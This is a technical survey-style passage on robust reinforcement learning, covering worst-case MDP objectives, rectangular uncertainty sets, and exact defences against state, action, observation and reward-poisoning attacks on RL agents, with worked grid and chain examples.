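# Robust Reinforcement Learning Beyond Tables: Defences with Function Approximation and Unknown Transition Models

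## Reinforcement learning, attacks on it, and the worst-case objective

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Robust reinforcement learning studies how to keep the agent performing well when the environment differs from the one it learned in, or when someone deliberately interferes. If an environment is small enough to write down in full, it is possible to compute exactly the policy with the best worst-case performance. Most environments of practical interest are too large and too poorly understood for this, and much of the research is about how far the exact method can be extended to them.

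### Decisions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Some papers instead fix the number of steps, called the horizon. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state an action, or probabilities over actions. Its return R(π, P) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and its value function v(s) is the return it would get starting from s.

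*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example that is useful for nearly everything below. An agent in a start state chooses left or right. Left leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p, and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. Right leads to the good state with probability 1 − p, and otherwise to the bad state. The agent then goes back to the start and chooses again. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the good state with probability q on each round has a return of about 4.74q. If p = 0.2, it should go right, which gives q = 0.8 and a return of 3.79.

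In larger problems an action that pays well now may lead somewhere poor, and the Bellman equation handles that trade-off:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The optimal value of a state is the highest expected sum, over all actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted optimal value of the next state. Exactly one function v satisfies this condition at every state. Value iteration converges to v by starting from any guess and repeatedly recomputing each state's value from the current values of its possible next states. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. A policy that picks a maximising action under v in each state is optimal from every starting state, so acting optimally in an ordinary MDP never requires memory or randomness.

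All of this is planning: it presupposes P and r. A learning agent has only samples, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Q-learning is the classic way to use them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and after each sample it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

where α is a small step size. The average over next states has gone, and in its place stands the single next state that happened to occur. Repeated visits do the averaging. With a table of Q-values the estimates converge to the right ones, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

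Robustness depends a good deal on where the samples come from. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) distinguish three sources: a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action, a fixed dataset collected beforehand, and live interaction. A dataset may lack the states that matter most under attack, and a live agent's mistakes have real consequences while it learns.

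### Where tables stop

A robot on a 10 by 10 grid has 100 states. With four moves per state, there are 400 Q-values, and the full transition table has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries. A laptop can sweep through the table almost instantly.

Now suppose the state is a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, a common input size for agents that play Atari games. Each of the 7,056 pixels has 256 possible levels, so there are 256⁷⁰⁵⁶ possible images, a number with 16,993 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no game would display, but the images that do occur are still far too many to list. An agent may never see the same one twice, which would leave Q-learning without the repeated visits it needs to average over.

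Function approximation avoids this problem by using a linear model or a neural network with a limited number of parameters to compute the value of any state, including states not seen in training. States share these parameters, so a correction made at one state also shifts the values of others, which lets the model generalise to new states. This sharing also means that the table's guarantees no longer automatically apply, and that changing a few pixels, which in a table would only select another entry, can change the network's output in unintended ways.

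### What an attacker can change

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits each time step into four exchanges between agent and environment, any of which an attacker can corrupt. In a state attack, the attacker pushes the grid robot into a different cell, and everything that follows starts from there. In an observation attack, the robot stays where it is but its sensor reports another cell, so it picks an action suited to that other cell. In an action attack, the robot chooses "north" but its motors receive "east". In a reward attack, the robot makes its chosen move and only the reward signal is false.

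An attacker with no limits would win trivially, so every analysis restricts what it can do. McMahan and colleagues define a set of feasible manipulations, which may depend on what has just happened. For instance, a doctored image must look like the true one. Other work caps the size of each change, or caps the total change over an episode at an attack budget B. The attacker usually tries to minimise the victim's reward, but it may instead try to make the victim follow a target policy that the attacker has chosen.

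Attacks also differ in when they occur. An attack in operation targets a policy that has finished learning, and the policy behaves as before once the attack stops. Poisoning, which means tampering with the rewards or data from which the agent learns, changes the policy itself, so the damage persists after the attack ends. For example, false rewards during training can lead the agent to learn almost any behaviour. After training, they can distort the total reward collected but cannot change the policy's actions, because the finished policy does not take rewards as input.

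Much of the mathematics applies whether or not there is an attacker. Ghosh and colleagues have in mind roads that lose friction in bad weather and patient populations that change over time. A defence against the worst plausible transition model also covers these cases, though it may be more conservative than necessary, because these changes aren't chosen to make the agent fail.

### The worst-case objective

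In the left-or-right example, the agent that trusted p = 0.2 went right and expected 3.79. If p is really 0.6, it gets 1.89, and going left would have earned 2.84. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) stressed in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies can be very sensitive to such errors. In practice, the probabilities are estimates, often poor ones.

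The robust approach replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set U, which contains every transition model the designer wants to be safe against, and seeks

max_π min_P R(π, P), with P ranging over U.

An MDP scored this way is called a robust MDP. The set U is often a ball of radius ρ around the nominal model, the one that generates the data. If the designer builds U from data so that it contains the true model with 95 per cent probability, then with at least that probability the policy performs no worse in the true model than its computed worst case.

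Suppose the estimate is p = 0.2 and the radius is ρ = 0.4, so that p may lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Going right guarantees a return of only 1.89. Tossing a fair coin each round reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, for a return of 2.37. No policy can guarantee more, because the set includes p = 0.5, where the choice of action makes no difference. This robust policy gains 0.47 over going right in the worst case but loses 1.42 if the estimate is correct. With ρ = 0.1, going right is still the best choice, so robustness doesn't reduce the return. The robust policy therefore depends on the radius, and readers need to know the radius to interpret a robust result.

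To solve such problems in general, one wants something like the Bellman equation, and this requires an assumption about the shape of U called rectangularity. In its strongest form, (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary may choose the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently of all the others. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, proved that under rectangularity the main results of ordinary dynamic programming have robust counterparts. The robust Bellman equation is

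v(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)], with P ranging over U(s, a),

where U(s, a) holds the allowed next-state distributions for that pair. Its right-hand side, read as an update, is the robust Bellman operator, and it shrinks errors by the same factor γ as before. The extra work is the inner minimisation, which can be cheap: for one well-chosen family of sets, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found the same worst-case complexity as for the ordinary recursion.

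Rectangularity often makes the adversary stronger than it should be. In the example, a single number p sets the odds of both actions. An (s, a)-rectangular version lets the adversary set them separately, so that left never reaches the good state and right reaches it with probability 0.4. This lowers the best guarantee from 2.37 to 1.89. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, requires independence only between states, so the two actions still share p. The agent then maximises over probabilities for its actions, not over single actions, and may have to randomise, as the coin-tosser does. Even s-rectangularity can give the adversary too much freedom. If a wet floor makes the whole grid slippery, the friction in one cell is strongly related to the friction in the next, and a rectangular set cannot represent that dependence.

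Convexity also matters for s-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that must pick either p = 0 or p = 1 and keep it. A policy without memory can guarantee a return of only 2.37. A policy that tosses a coin once, observes the resulting state, and from then on makes whichever choice leads to the good state guarantees 4.29. This advantage vanishes if the adversary can also pick any value in between, because it can then choose p = 0.5 and leave the policy nothing to learn.

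*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) showed that finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard when the uncertainty set has no special structure, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for all cases. Even finding the worst case of one given policy can be that hard, according to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Grand-Clément's proof that this evaluation is NP-hard, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, uses a directed graph whose n nodes are the states. The agent has no choices, and it receives a reward of 1 only at the node where it starts. The adversary sets the transition probabilities along the edges to keep the agent away from that node for as long as possible, but the probabilities entering each node must sum to one, as must those leaving it. The return cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and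 the adversary can achieve this value if and only if the graph has a cycle that visits every node exactly once. Deciding whether such a cycle exists is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the rule about incoming probabilities, which makes the transition probabilities at different states depend on each other. Rectangularity forbids this dependence.

Attacks fit the same objective, with the attacker's strategy ν in place of the transition model: max_π min_ν R(π, ν). State and action attacks change what happens next, so one can often rewrite them as uncertainty about transitions and rewards. Observation attacks are harder to rewrite this way because they corrupt the policy's input rather than the environment, and a policy that receives the same input in two different states has to act the same way in both. McMahan and colleagues prove that when observation attacks are allowed, finding even an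 approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general. Without such attacks, they can efficiently compute optimal defences among policies that need no memory of the past.

### Attacking, defending, certifying and testing

Papers on robustness do four different jobs, and a result about one often passes for a result about another.

Finding the best attack on a fixed policy means computing min_ν R(π, ν) for one π. The frozen policy is just part of the attacker's surroundings, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP of its own. Finding the best policy is the full max-min problem, and much harder, because each candidate policy brings a new best attack with it. Certifying means proving a lower bound on what a given policy earns under every attack within the budget, or proving that no such attack can change its action. Testing means running the policy against some particular attack ν̂ and recording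 the return. For any policy, apart from sampling error in the test,

certificate ≤ min_ν R(π, ν) ≤ return under ν̂.

A weak attack overstates robustness because it misses the policy's weak spot. A certificate usually understates it, sometimes by a lot, because the analyst makes the proof manageable by assuming a stronger attacker than the real one. For example, the policy that always goes right has a true worst-case return of 1.89 when p can be as high as 0.6. A tester who tries nothing above p = 0.3 reports 3.32, while an analyst who can prove only that p stays below 0.7 certifies a return of at least 1.42. When the two figures are far apart, it is hard to tell whether the policy is fragile or the proof is loose without a stronger attack or a tighter proof.

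The distinction matters in practice because most defences have been tested only against particular attacks, with no proof that they withstand others. McMahan and colleagues complain that nearly all proposed defences target one known attack, so the attacker need only design another. Broader testing partly addresses this problem. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust algorithms under 273 perturbation settings, covering observations, actions, dynamics, rewards and delays. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the perturbations grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

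## Exact defences in small, fully known environments

If an environment fits in a table and its transition probabilities are all known, a defender can compute the best possible protection exactly. Two papers do this for different threats. McMahan and colleagues protect a policy in operation from an attacker who can corrupt any of the four exchanges between agent and environment. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) protects an agent that has to plan from a reward table that an attacker has already falsified.

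### The attacker's decision problem

To choose a robust policy, the victim must know how much damage the best attack would do to each candidate. When the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, which McMahan and colleagues call the meta-MDP. It splits each time step of the original environment into four subtimes, one for each thing the attacker can tamper with.

| Subtime | Attacker's state | Attacker's choice | What follows |
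|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | a replacement state s† | the environment generates an observation o from s† |
| 2 | (s, o) | a replacement observation o† | the victim draws an action a from π(o†) |
| 3 | (s, o, a) | a replacement action a† | the environment generates a reward r for a† |
| 4 | (s, o, a, r) | a replacement reward r† | the attacker collects g(s, a, r†) and the next state arrives |

In each row, s, o and a are the values left after any tampering in earlier rows. F is the set of feasible manipulations in the attacker's current state. If F contains only the true value, the attacker cannot carry out that kind of attack. The function g is the attacker's reward. For a saboteur, who wants only to hurt the victim, g is minus the reward the victim receives. For an attacker who wants the victim to imitate a target policy π†, g is 1 when the action matches π†(s) and 0 otherwise.

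Since g arrives only at every fourth subtime, the meta-MDP uses the discount factor γ^(1/4) (about 0.974 for γ = 0.9), so that four subtimes together discount by γ. The first reward comes three subtimes in, which scales all the attacker's values by γ^(3/4) but doesn't change which attack is best.

Any standard planning algorithm will find an optimal attack. At least one optimal attack is deterministic and uses only what has happened within the current time step.

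The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original. For a fully observable grid with 100 cells, five moves and three possible rewards, it has at most 100 + 10,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 = 210,100 states. If the victim's policy and the rewards are deterministic, the attacker needs only the original 100 states, with more actions in each. Showing the victim a false cell s†, for example, makes it take the move π(s†) from its true cell s. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn the optimal attack by interacting with both, using only polynomially many samples. A version for linear models also exists and belongs with the learned attacks discussed later.

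### The defence as a Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds. McMahan and colleagues cast the victim as the player who commits. Write V(π, ν) for the victim's return when it uses policy π and the attacker uses ν, and BR(π) for the set of attacks that are best for the attacker against π. The optimal defence is

π* = argmax_π min V(π, ν), with ν ranging over BR(π).

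When several attacks are equally good for the attacker, taking the minimum means the victim assumes the one that hurts it most. Against a saboteur, every best response minimises the victim's return, so the formula reduces to the max-min objective of robust MDPs. The victim does not rely on any announced attack method because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, an attacker could lie to lure the victim into a policy that suits the attacker.

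If the attacker can only replace actions, and an episode lasts H steps, the victim can find this defence by working backwards from the last step. Let V_h(s) and W_h(s) be the victim's and the attacker's values from step h onwards. For each action a that the victim might choose in s, the attacker's best replies are

BR_h(s, a) = argmax { g_h(s, a†, r_h(s, a†)) + E[W_{h+1}(s′)] }, with a† ranging over F(s, a),

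and the victim then picks the action that attains

V_h(s) = maxₐ min { r_h(s, a†) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)] }, with a† ranging over BR_h(s, a).

In both lines, s′ is drawn from P_h(· | s, a†). The paper's main text writes the action in the attacker's reward term as a, but it should be a†, because the reward in the meta-MDP definition and the appendix equations depends on the action that the environment actually receives.

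Against a saboteur, the minimum runs over all of F(s, a), and the second line becomes a finite-horizon form of the robust Bellman equation. The uncertainty set U(s, a) contains one next-state distribution, with its reward, for each action the attacker could substitute. It is (s, a)-rectangular. This assumption usually exaggerates the adversary's power, but it doesn't here, because the attacker can choose separately for every state and action.

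The victim gains nothing from randomising here, because an action attacker sees the move the victim has drawn before replacing it. In the left-or-right example, tossing a coin helped because the adversary had to fix p before the coin landed.

Attacks on rewards and states fit into the same recursion. Against a saboteur who can use all three,

V_h(s) = maxₐ min_a† { E_r[min_r† r†] + E_s′[min_s† V_{h+1}(s†)] }.

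Each minimum is taken after the random event that the attacker observes. The attacker replaces the action after the victim chooses it, replaces the reward after the environment draws it, and moves the victim after the next state is known. The victim's payoff in this model is the reward after tampering. If the attacker tampers only with rewards during operation, the defence can therefore only steer the victim towards states where the attacker can change the reward less.

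In a finite-horizon problem, the recursion finds the best memoryless defence in polynomial time, whatever the attacker's goal, if the victim sees the true state and any rewards the attacker can falsify take finitely many values. For infinite-horizon discounted problems, McMahan and colleagues have a polynomial-time result only for saboteurs. In that case the victim can also learn the defence from polynomially many samples. They leave open whether a policy with memory could guarantee more.

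### Why observation attacks are harder

The recursion fails under observation attacks because the victim no longer knows which state it is in, and so can't look up V_h(s). The proof that defence is hard starts from a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives a signal o(s) in place of the state s. It then makes the state fully visible and adds an attacker whose only feasible move in state s is to display o(s). Defending against this attacker is the same problem as acting well in the original MDP. Finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy for partially observable MDPs is NP-hard, so the defence problem is NP-hard too.

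The attacker in this proof has no decisions to make, so the difficulty comes entirely from the victim's missing information. The victim can recover some of this information by remembering what happened earlier. For example, a grid robot that was in one corner a moment ago cannot now be in the opposite one, whatever its sensor reports. The best defence against observation attacks therefore generally depends on the whole history. The attacker's best response then depends on the history as well, so both players have far more strategies to consider. Against any fixed memoryless policy, however, the best observation attack is still the solution of a polynomial-sized meta-MDP.

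### The grid experiment

McMahan and colleagues tested both halves of the theory on a 10 by 10 grid with an episode length of 20. The victim starts in the top-left cell. It earns 1 for entering the bottom-right cell and 1 more for each step it stays there, and it loses 20 for entering a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3, with 1 for arriving and 2 for the remaining two steps.

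The attacker is a saboteur who can act only in two unmonitored regions, in the top-right and bottom-left corners of the grid. The optimal policy that ignores attacks passes through the top-right region. The optimal observation attack there lowers its return from 3 to −100, the optimal state attack to 0, and the optimal action attack to −160. The victim does not reach the goal in any of these runs, so a return of −100 means it entered lava five times, and −160 means eight times.

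State attacks, which move the victim around the grid, do the least damage because the victim still sees where it is and controls its own moves, so it walks straight out of any lava it lands in. An action attacker can force it back in. This ordering depends on the rules of the environment, particularly the penalty for entering lava and the regions where the attacker can act, so it is not a general ranking of attacks.

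The defence algorithm returns a policy that passes between the two unmonitored regions and earns 3 even under the strongest attack. No defence, including one against observation attacks, could earn more, because 3 is also the maximum without an attacker. The general hardness result therefore does not prevent finding an optimal defence on this grid.

This grid makes defence easy, however. Many routes from corner to corner take 18 moves, and one of them avoids both regions, so the victim can be robust without losing any reward. If the safe route had been two moves longer, the victim would have arrived on the last step and earned 1. The defence also relies on knowing which cells the attacker can reach. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that even an optimal defence may be of little use against an attacker who is too powerful, and suggest better detection to restrict what the attacker can do.

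### Planning from falsified rewards

Banihashem and colleagues study an attack that ends before the agent starts to plan. The agent receives a complete MDP with correct transitions, but the attacker has changed the true reward table r to r̂. The policy is judged by its return under r, which the agent never sees.

With no further assumptions the task is hopeless, because r could be anything. The defence works because the attacker is economical. It wants a particular deterministic policy π† to look best, by a margin ε, and it changes the rewards as little as possible to achieve this. Write J(π; r) for the policy's score, its return multiplied by 1 − γ. The attacker chooses r̂ to

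minimise ‖r̂ − r‖₂ subject to J(π†; r̂) ≥ J(π; r̂) + ε for every other deterministic policy π.

The norm ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. There are exponentially many rival policies, but it is enough to check those that differ from π† in a single state. With 100 states and four actions, this gives 300 constraints instead of about 10⁶⁰. The formulation also requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. If π† never reached some state, changing its action there would not alter its score, so no choice of rewards could create the margin.

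Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the attack with a single state and seven actions. The true rewards include 10 for a₁, 9 for a₇ and 3 for a₄, the attacker's target. With ε = 1, the smallest effective change lowers a₁ and a₇ to 7 and raises a₄ to 8. The attacker doesn't change the other actions because their rewards are already below 7. An agent that trusts the altered rewards picks a₄ and receives a true reward of 3.

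An agent that knows how the attacker works can infer from the doctored table that any action trailing a₄ by more than 1 is unchanged, since changing it would have served no purpose. The attacker may have lowered an action that trails by exactly 1, and by any amount. For every unit it took from such an action, it also added one to a₄, because splitting the change this way minimises the sum of squared changes.

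The same reasoning works with many states, though it needs a way to describe how one change of action affects visits elsewhere. The occupancy measure ψ^π(s, a) is the discounted fraction of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s. Its entries sum to one, and the score is simply J(π; r) = Σ ψ^π(s, a) r(s, a). For each state s and action a ≠ π†(s), let d(s, a) be the occupancy measure of the policy that switches to a in s and otherwise follows π†, minus the occupancy measure of π† itself. Call the pair tight if this switch lowers the poisoned score by exactly ε, and let Θ be the set of tight pairs. Then r could be the true reward table if and only if

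r = r̂ + Σ α(s, a) d(s, a), with the sum over Θ and every α(s, a) ≥ 0.

This set of candidates serves as an uncertainty set. Unlike the sets in the previous section, it contains rewards rather than transition models, and the agent derives it from the doctored table instead of choosing a radius. It is also unbounded, because the coefficients α can be arbitrarily large.

Unboundedness makes the defence simple. Under a candidate r, the score of a policy with occupancy measure ψ is

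⟨ψ, r̂⟩ + Σ α(s, a) ⟨d(s, a), ψ⟩,

where ⟨·, ·⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. If any ⟨d(s, a), ψ⟩ is negative, a large enough α makes the score as low as you like. A policy with a finite worst case must therefore keep all these terms at zero or above, and its worst case is then α = 0, which is just its poisoned score. So the agent has to solve

maximise ⟨ψ, r̂⟩ subject to ⟨d(s, a), ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every tight pair,

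together with constraints ensuring that some policy can produce ψ:

Σₐ ψ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s̃, ã) ψ(s̃, ã) for every s, and ψ ≥ 0.

Here μ₀ is the distribution of the starting state, and the last sum runs over all previous states s̃ and actions ã. The equation sets the time spent in a state equal to the time that flows into it. The whole problem is linear in ψ, so standard linear programming solves it. The defence policy π_D takes action a in state s with probability ψ(s, a) / Σ_b ψ(s, b).

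With seven actions and one state, the constraints require the agent to choose a₁ and a₇ each at least as often as a₄. Under the doctored rewards, the best policy that meets these constraints chooses each of the three actions with probability one third. Its true value is (10 + 3 + 9)/3 = 22/3, or about 7.33, and its poisoned value is the same because the reward the attacker moved from a₁ and a₇ to a₄ cancels out.

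The general guarantee is J(π_D; r) ≥ J(π_D; r̂), which means that the true return is at least the poisoned return. This is a certificate in the sense used here, because the agent can compute the right-hand side from what it sees. It is also the best guarantee available, because no other policy has a higher worst-case return over the candidate tables. The linear programme for the ‖·‖₂ version takes polynomial time, although McMahan and colleagues say this defence cannot be computed efficiently.

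### The four-state chain

A chain of four states, s₀ to s₃, illustrates the method when actions do affect transitions. The agent starts in s₀ and can go left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in one of the other three states at random. The true rewards are −2.5 in s₀, 0.5 in s₁ and s₂, and −0.5 in s₃, regardless of the action. Under the best policy, the agent moves back and forth between s₁ and s₂. The attacker wants the agent to go right in every state and so end up in s₃.

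| Policy | Score under true rewards | Score under poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Attacker's target | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The paper's figure caption swaps the target's two scores. The scores given above match the table in the figure, and recomputing them from the listed rewards and transitions gives the same values.

The attacker lowers the reward for going left in s₂ from 0.5 to 0.07. It also lowers the reward for going right in s₁, even though it wants the agent to take that action. It does this because an agent that goes left in s₂ returns to s₁ more often, so making s₁ less rewarding discourages going left.

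The defence goes left in s₂ with probability 0.94 and right everywhere else. It recovers about 60 per cent of the loss the attack would have caused. The remaining loss comes largely from s₃, where the defence goes right and stays because the doctored table gives a reward of 0.19 for staying and −0.5 for leaving. The defence has the same score under both reward tables because it satisfies its constraint with equality. This lack of slack matters a good deal once the transition model contains errors.

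### When the defence does worse than obeying

The guarantee concerns the defence's own return and does not promise an improvement on the attacker's target policy. Subtracting one score from the other gives

J(π_D; r) − J(π†; r) = [J(π_D; r̂) − J(π†; r̂)] + Σ α(s, a) [⟨d(s, a), ψ_D⟩ − ⟨d(s, a), ψ†⟩],

where ψ_D and ψ† are the two policies' occupancy measures. The first bracket is never positive, because π† is optimal under the poisoned rewards. The defence has to make up this deficit through the sum, which it can do only if the attack was large enough.

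Suppose the agent sees the same doctored values as before, 7 for a₁ and a₇ and 8 for a₄, but the true values were 7.2, 7.2 and 7.6. The attacker's target, a₄, was already the best action, and the attack only widened its lead. The defence still earns 7.33, but choosing a₄ would have earned 7.6. If there was no attack and a₄ really is worth 8, the defence earns 0.67 less than choosing a₄. The agent can't distinguish these cases from the one where a₄ is worth 3, since it sees the same table each time.

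These losses are small, but Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, identify a case in which the loss is unbounded. If ⟨d(s, a), ψ_D⟩ is smaller than ⟨d(s, a), ψ†⟩ for some tight pair, the corresponding term in the sum is negative, and a large enough α can make the defence worse than the target policy by any amount. The guarantee still holds because the defence's true return is at least its poisoned return, but the target policy's true return is far higher than its return under the doctored table.

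If no tight pair behaves this way, the earlier version bounds how far the defence can fall below the optimal policy. When actions do not affect transitions and the target policy's shortfall is Δ, the defence's shortfall is at most the larger of |S|ε and Δ/2 + (|S| − ½)ε, where |S| is the number of states. In the seven-action example, Δ is 7, the bound is 4, and the actual shortfall is 2.67. No defence can improve substantially on the factor of one half in every instance.

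The 2021 version gives a sufficient condition for environments where actions do influence transitions. Switching one action of π† must not change the visiting frequency of any state by more than the square of the lowest frequency with which any policy visits any state. With 100 states, the lowest frequency is at most 0.01, so the permitted change is at most 0.0001. In most problems where planning ahead matters, an action affects where the agent goes by much more than that. The defence may still beat the target in those problems, but an agent would have to check the inequality for each tight pair to rule out the unlimited loss.

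### Knowing the attacker's margin and cost

So far the agent has known ε. If it knows only an upper limit ε_D, it can measure the smallest gap in the doctored table between π† and any policy that differs from it in one state. If an attack took place and ε_D is high enough, this gap is exactly ε, and the agent arrives at the same defence as if it had known ε. If ε_D is too low, the defence is π†, and the agent has no protection. If ε_D is high and there was no attack, the agent may abandon an optimal policy. Raising ε_D therefore gives more protection but can reduce performance when there is no attack, much as a larger radius does in a robust MDP.

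A strategic attacker can defeat any fixed ε_D by choosing a larger margin, although this requires bigger changes to the rewards. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, by Nika, Singla and Radanovic, studies a game repeated over T rounds, in which the defender adjusts ε_D as it goes. For one of their algorithms, the total shortfall compared with always using the best parameter in hindsight grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the margin in advance, but it must be able to tolerate many attacks.

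How the attacker measures the overall size of its changes matters just as much. Banihashem and colleagues work out what the agent can achieve depending on what it knows about this measure. In the table below, an ℓ_p norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change.

| What the agent knows about the cost | Is there a guarantee? | Finding the optimal defence |
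|---|---|---|
| Nothing: even a constant cost is possible | No | no defence has a finite worst case |
| An ℓ_p norm with p finite but unknown | Yes | NP-hard |
| The ℓ∞ norm | Not for some poisoned tables | NP-hard |
| The ℓ₂ norm | Yes | linear programme |
| The ℓ₁ norm | Yes | convex programme |

The ℓ∞ norm is difficult because it measures only the attacker's largest change. The attacker can make every other change just as large without increasing the norm, so it has no reason to limit how much information it erases. If the agent knows only that p is finite, a simple but suboptimal defence is to avoid the target's action in every state. Any policy that does this earns at least its poisoned return. In the seven-action example, this means choosing a₁ or a₇ for a guaranteed 7, slightly less than the 7.33 available to an agent that knows p = 2. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's methods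 might reasonably prefer this rule because it requires much less knowledge.

### What the exact methods require

Both defences take the attack model as given. The Stackelberg defence requires the feasible sets F. It also requires the attacker's goal g, unless the victim assumes a saboteur, which is safe but may be more cautious than necessary. The reward defence assumes that the attacker minimises a known cost, has a single deterministic target and leaves the transitions alone. If these assumptions are wrong, better estimates of the environment and more computing power do not help. For instance, the reward defence does not cover an attacker who corrupts a limited number of training episodes in arbitrary ways, which calls for the methods discussed later under poisoned training data.

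Exact defences become impractical in large state spaces because they enumerate every state. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of table entries, which doesn't help when the table is too big to write down. Backward induction visits every state at every time step. The linear programme has a variable for every state-action pair, and Banihashem and colleagues put its worst-case running time in the order of |S|⁴|A|⁴, where |A| is the number of actions. On a laptop, their defence for a chain with two actions took 0.05 seconds with four states and 1.83 seconds with 100. In the experiments on returns, the defence clearly beat the target policy whenever ε_D was at least ε, but the environments had only 9 and 18 states, too few to test how well it scales.

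The attacker's options also become too numerous to list. An attacker who can shift each pixel of an 84 by 84 image up or down by one level, or leave it alone, has 3⁷⁰⁵⁶ false observations to choose from. Finding the minimum over F, which takes 100 comparisons on the grid, becomes a hard optimisation problem. Banihashem and colleagues name function approximation as an open direction for both attack and defence, and ask first how the attacker's problem would have to change. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies attacks on linear MDPs, in which transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features.

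When the model has to be learned, the reward defence is hard to use even on a small table, because it must identify the tight pairs exactly. Banihashem and colleagues count a pair as tight if its gap is within 0.0001 of ε. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, estimating a single entry that accurately takes about 100 million samples. They tested the problem by adding random noise to the rewards. Noise added before the attack did less harm, since the attacker still produced a table with exact ties. Noise added afterwards destroyed the ties, and the defence missed pairs it should have protected, though it still did better than the target policy on average. They also tried a tolerance of 0.1, which was as large as the true margin it was meant to detect. This helped with noisy rewards but lowered the return without noise, because the agent then guarded against changes that no attacker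 had made.

Errors in the transition probabilities affect the two methods differently. In backward induction, the harm is proportional to the size of the error. If one per cent of the probability at some step is in the wrong place, the expected value there is off by at most one per cent of the range of possible values. On the lava grid, where entering lava at every step would bring a total penalty of 400, that could be about 4, more than the whole return of 3. But the error is bounded, so a designer can allow for it by enlarging the uncertainty set.

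The reward defence has no such margin. An agent with a slightly wrong transition model computes slightly wrong vectors d(s, a), so a constraint that holds exactly according to its model may actually be slightly violated. The coefficient α, which is as large as the attack was, then multiplies this violation. The chain's policy satisfies its constraint with no slack, so an error in the wrong direction voids the guarantee. If the true rewards are known to lie in some range, α and the damage are both limited, but the linear programme does not use such a limit.

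McMahan and colleagues prove that, in small tabular environments without observation attacks, the victim can learn the Stackelberg defence without knowing the exact transition probabilities. It learns from the outcomes of interacting with the true environment and the attacker together. This requires the attacker to be present during training and to play its role in the game, which a real attacker has little reason to do.

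## Learning the worst case when the transition model is unknown

The exact defences read transition probabilities from a table. Suppose the table still fits in memory but its entries are unknown, so the agent has to learn from samples. Ordinary Q-learning works in this setting because a single observed next state gives the right update on average. A robust agent, however, needs the expected value under the worst model in the uncertainty set, and it observes only next states drawn from the nominal model.

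Throughout, the rewards are known and the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular. P₀ is the nominal next-state distribution for one state-action pair, P is the distribution the adversary chooses, and v(s′) is the value of next state s′.

### Three ways to measure distance

Most of the literature defines the set as all distributions within distance ρ of P₀, using one of three measures:

- Total variation (TV): ½ Σ |P(s′) − P₀(s′)| ≤ ρ
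- Chi-square (χ²): Σ (P(s′) − P₀(s′))² / P₀(s′) ≤ ρ
- Kullback–Leibler (KL): Σ P(s′) log[P(s′) / P₀(s′)] ≤ ρ

The TV radius is the amount of probability the adversary may move. The other two measures depend on how large each change is relative to the original probability, so adding a given amount to a rare outcome uses more of the radius than adding it to a common one.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, so the nominal mean is 9. If the adversary raises the chance of the bad state to 0.16, the mean drops to 8.4. This shift has a TV distance of 0.06, a χ² distance of 0.04 and a KL distance of about 0.017, so a radius means little without its measure. Papers also define the same measure differently. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) halves the χ² distance,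 which would make the χ² radius here 0.02. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) omits the ½ in the TV distance, which would make the TV radius 0.12.

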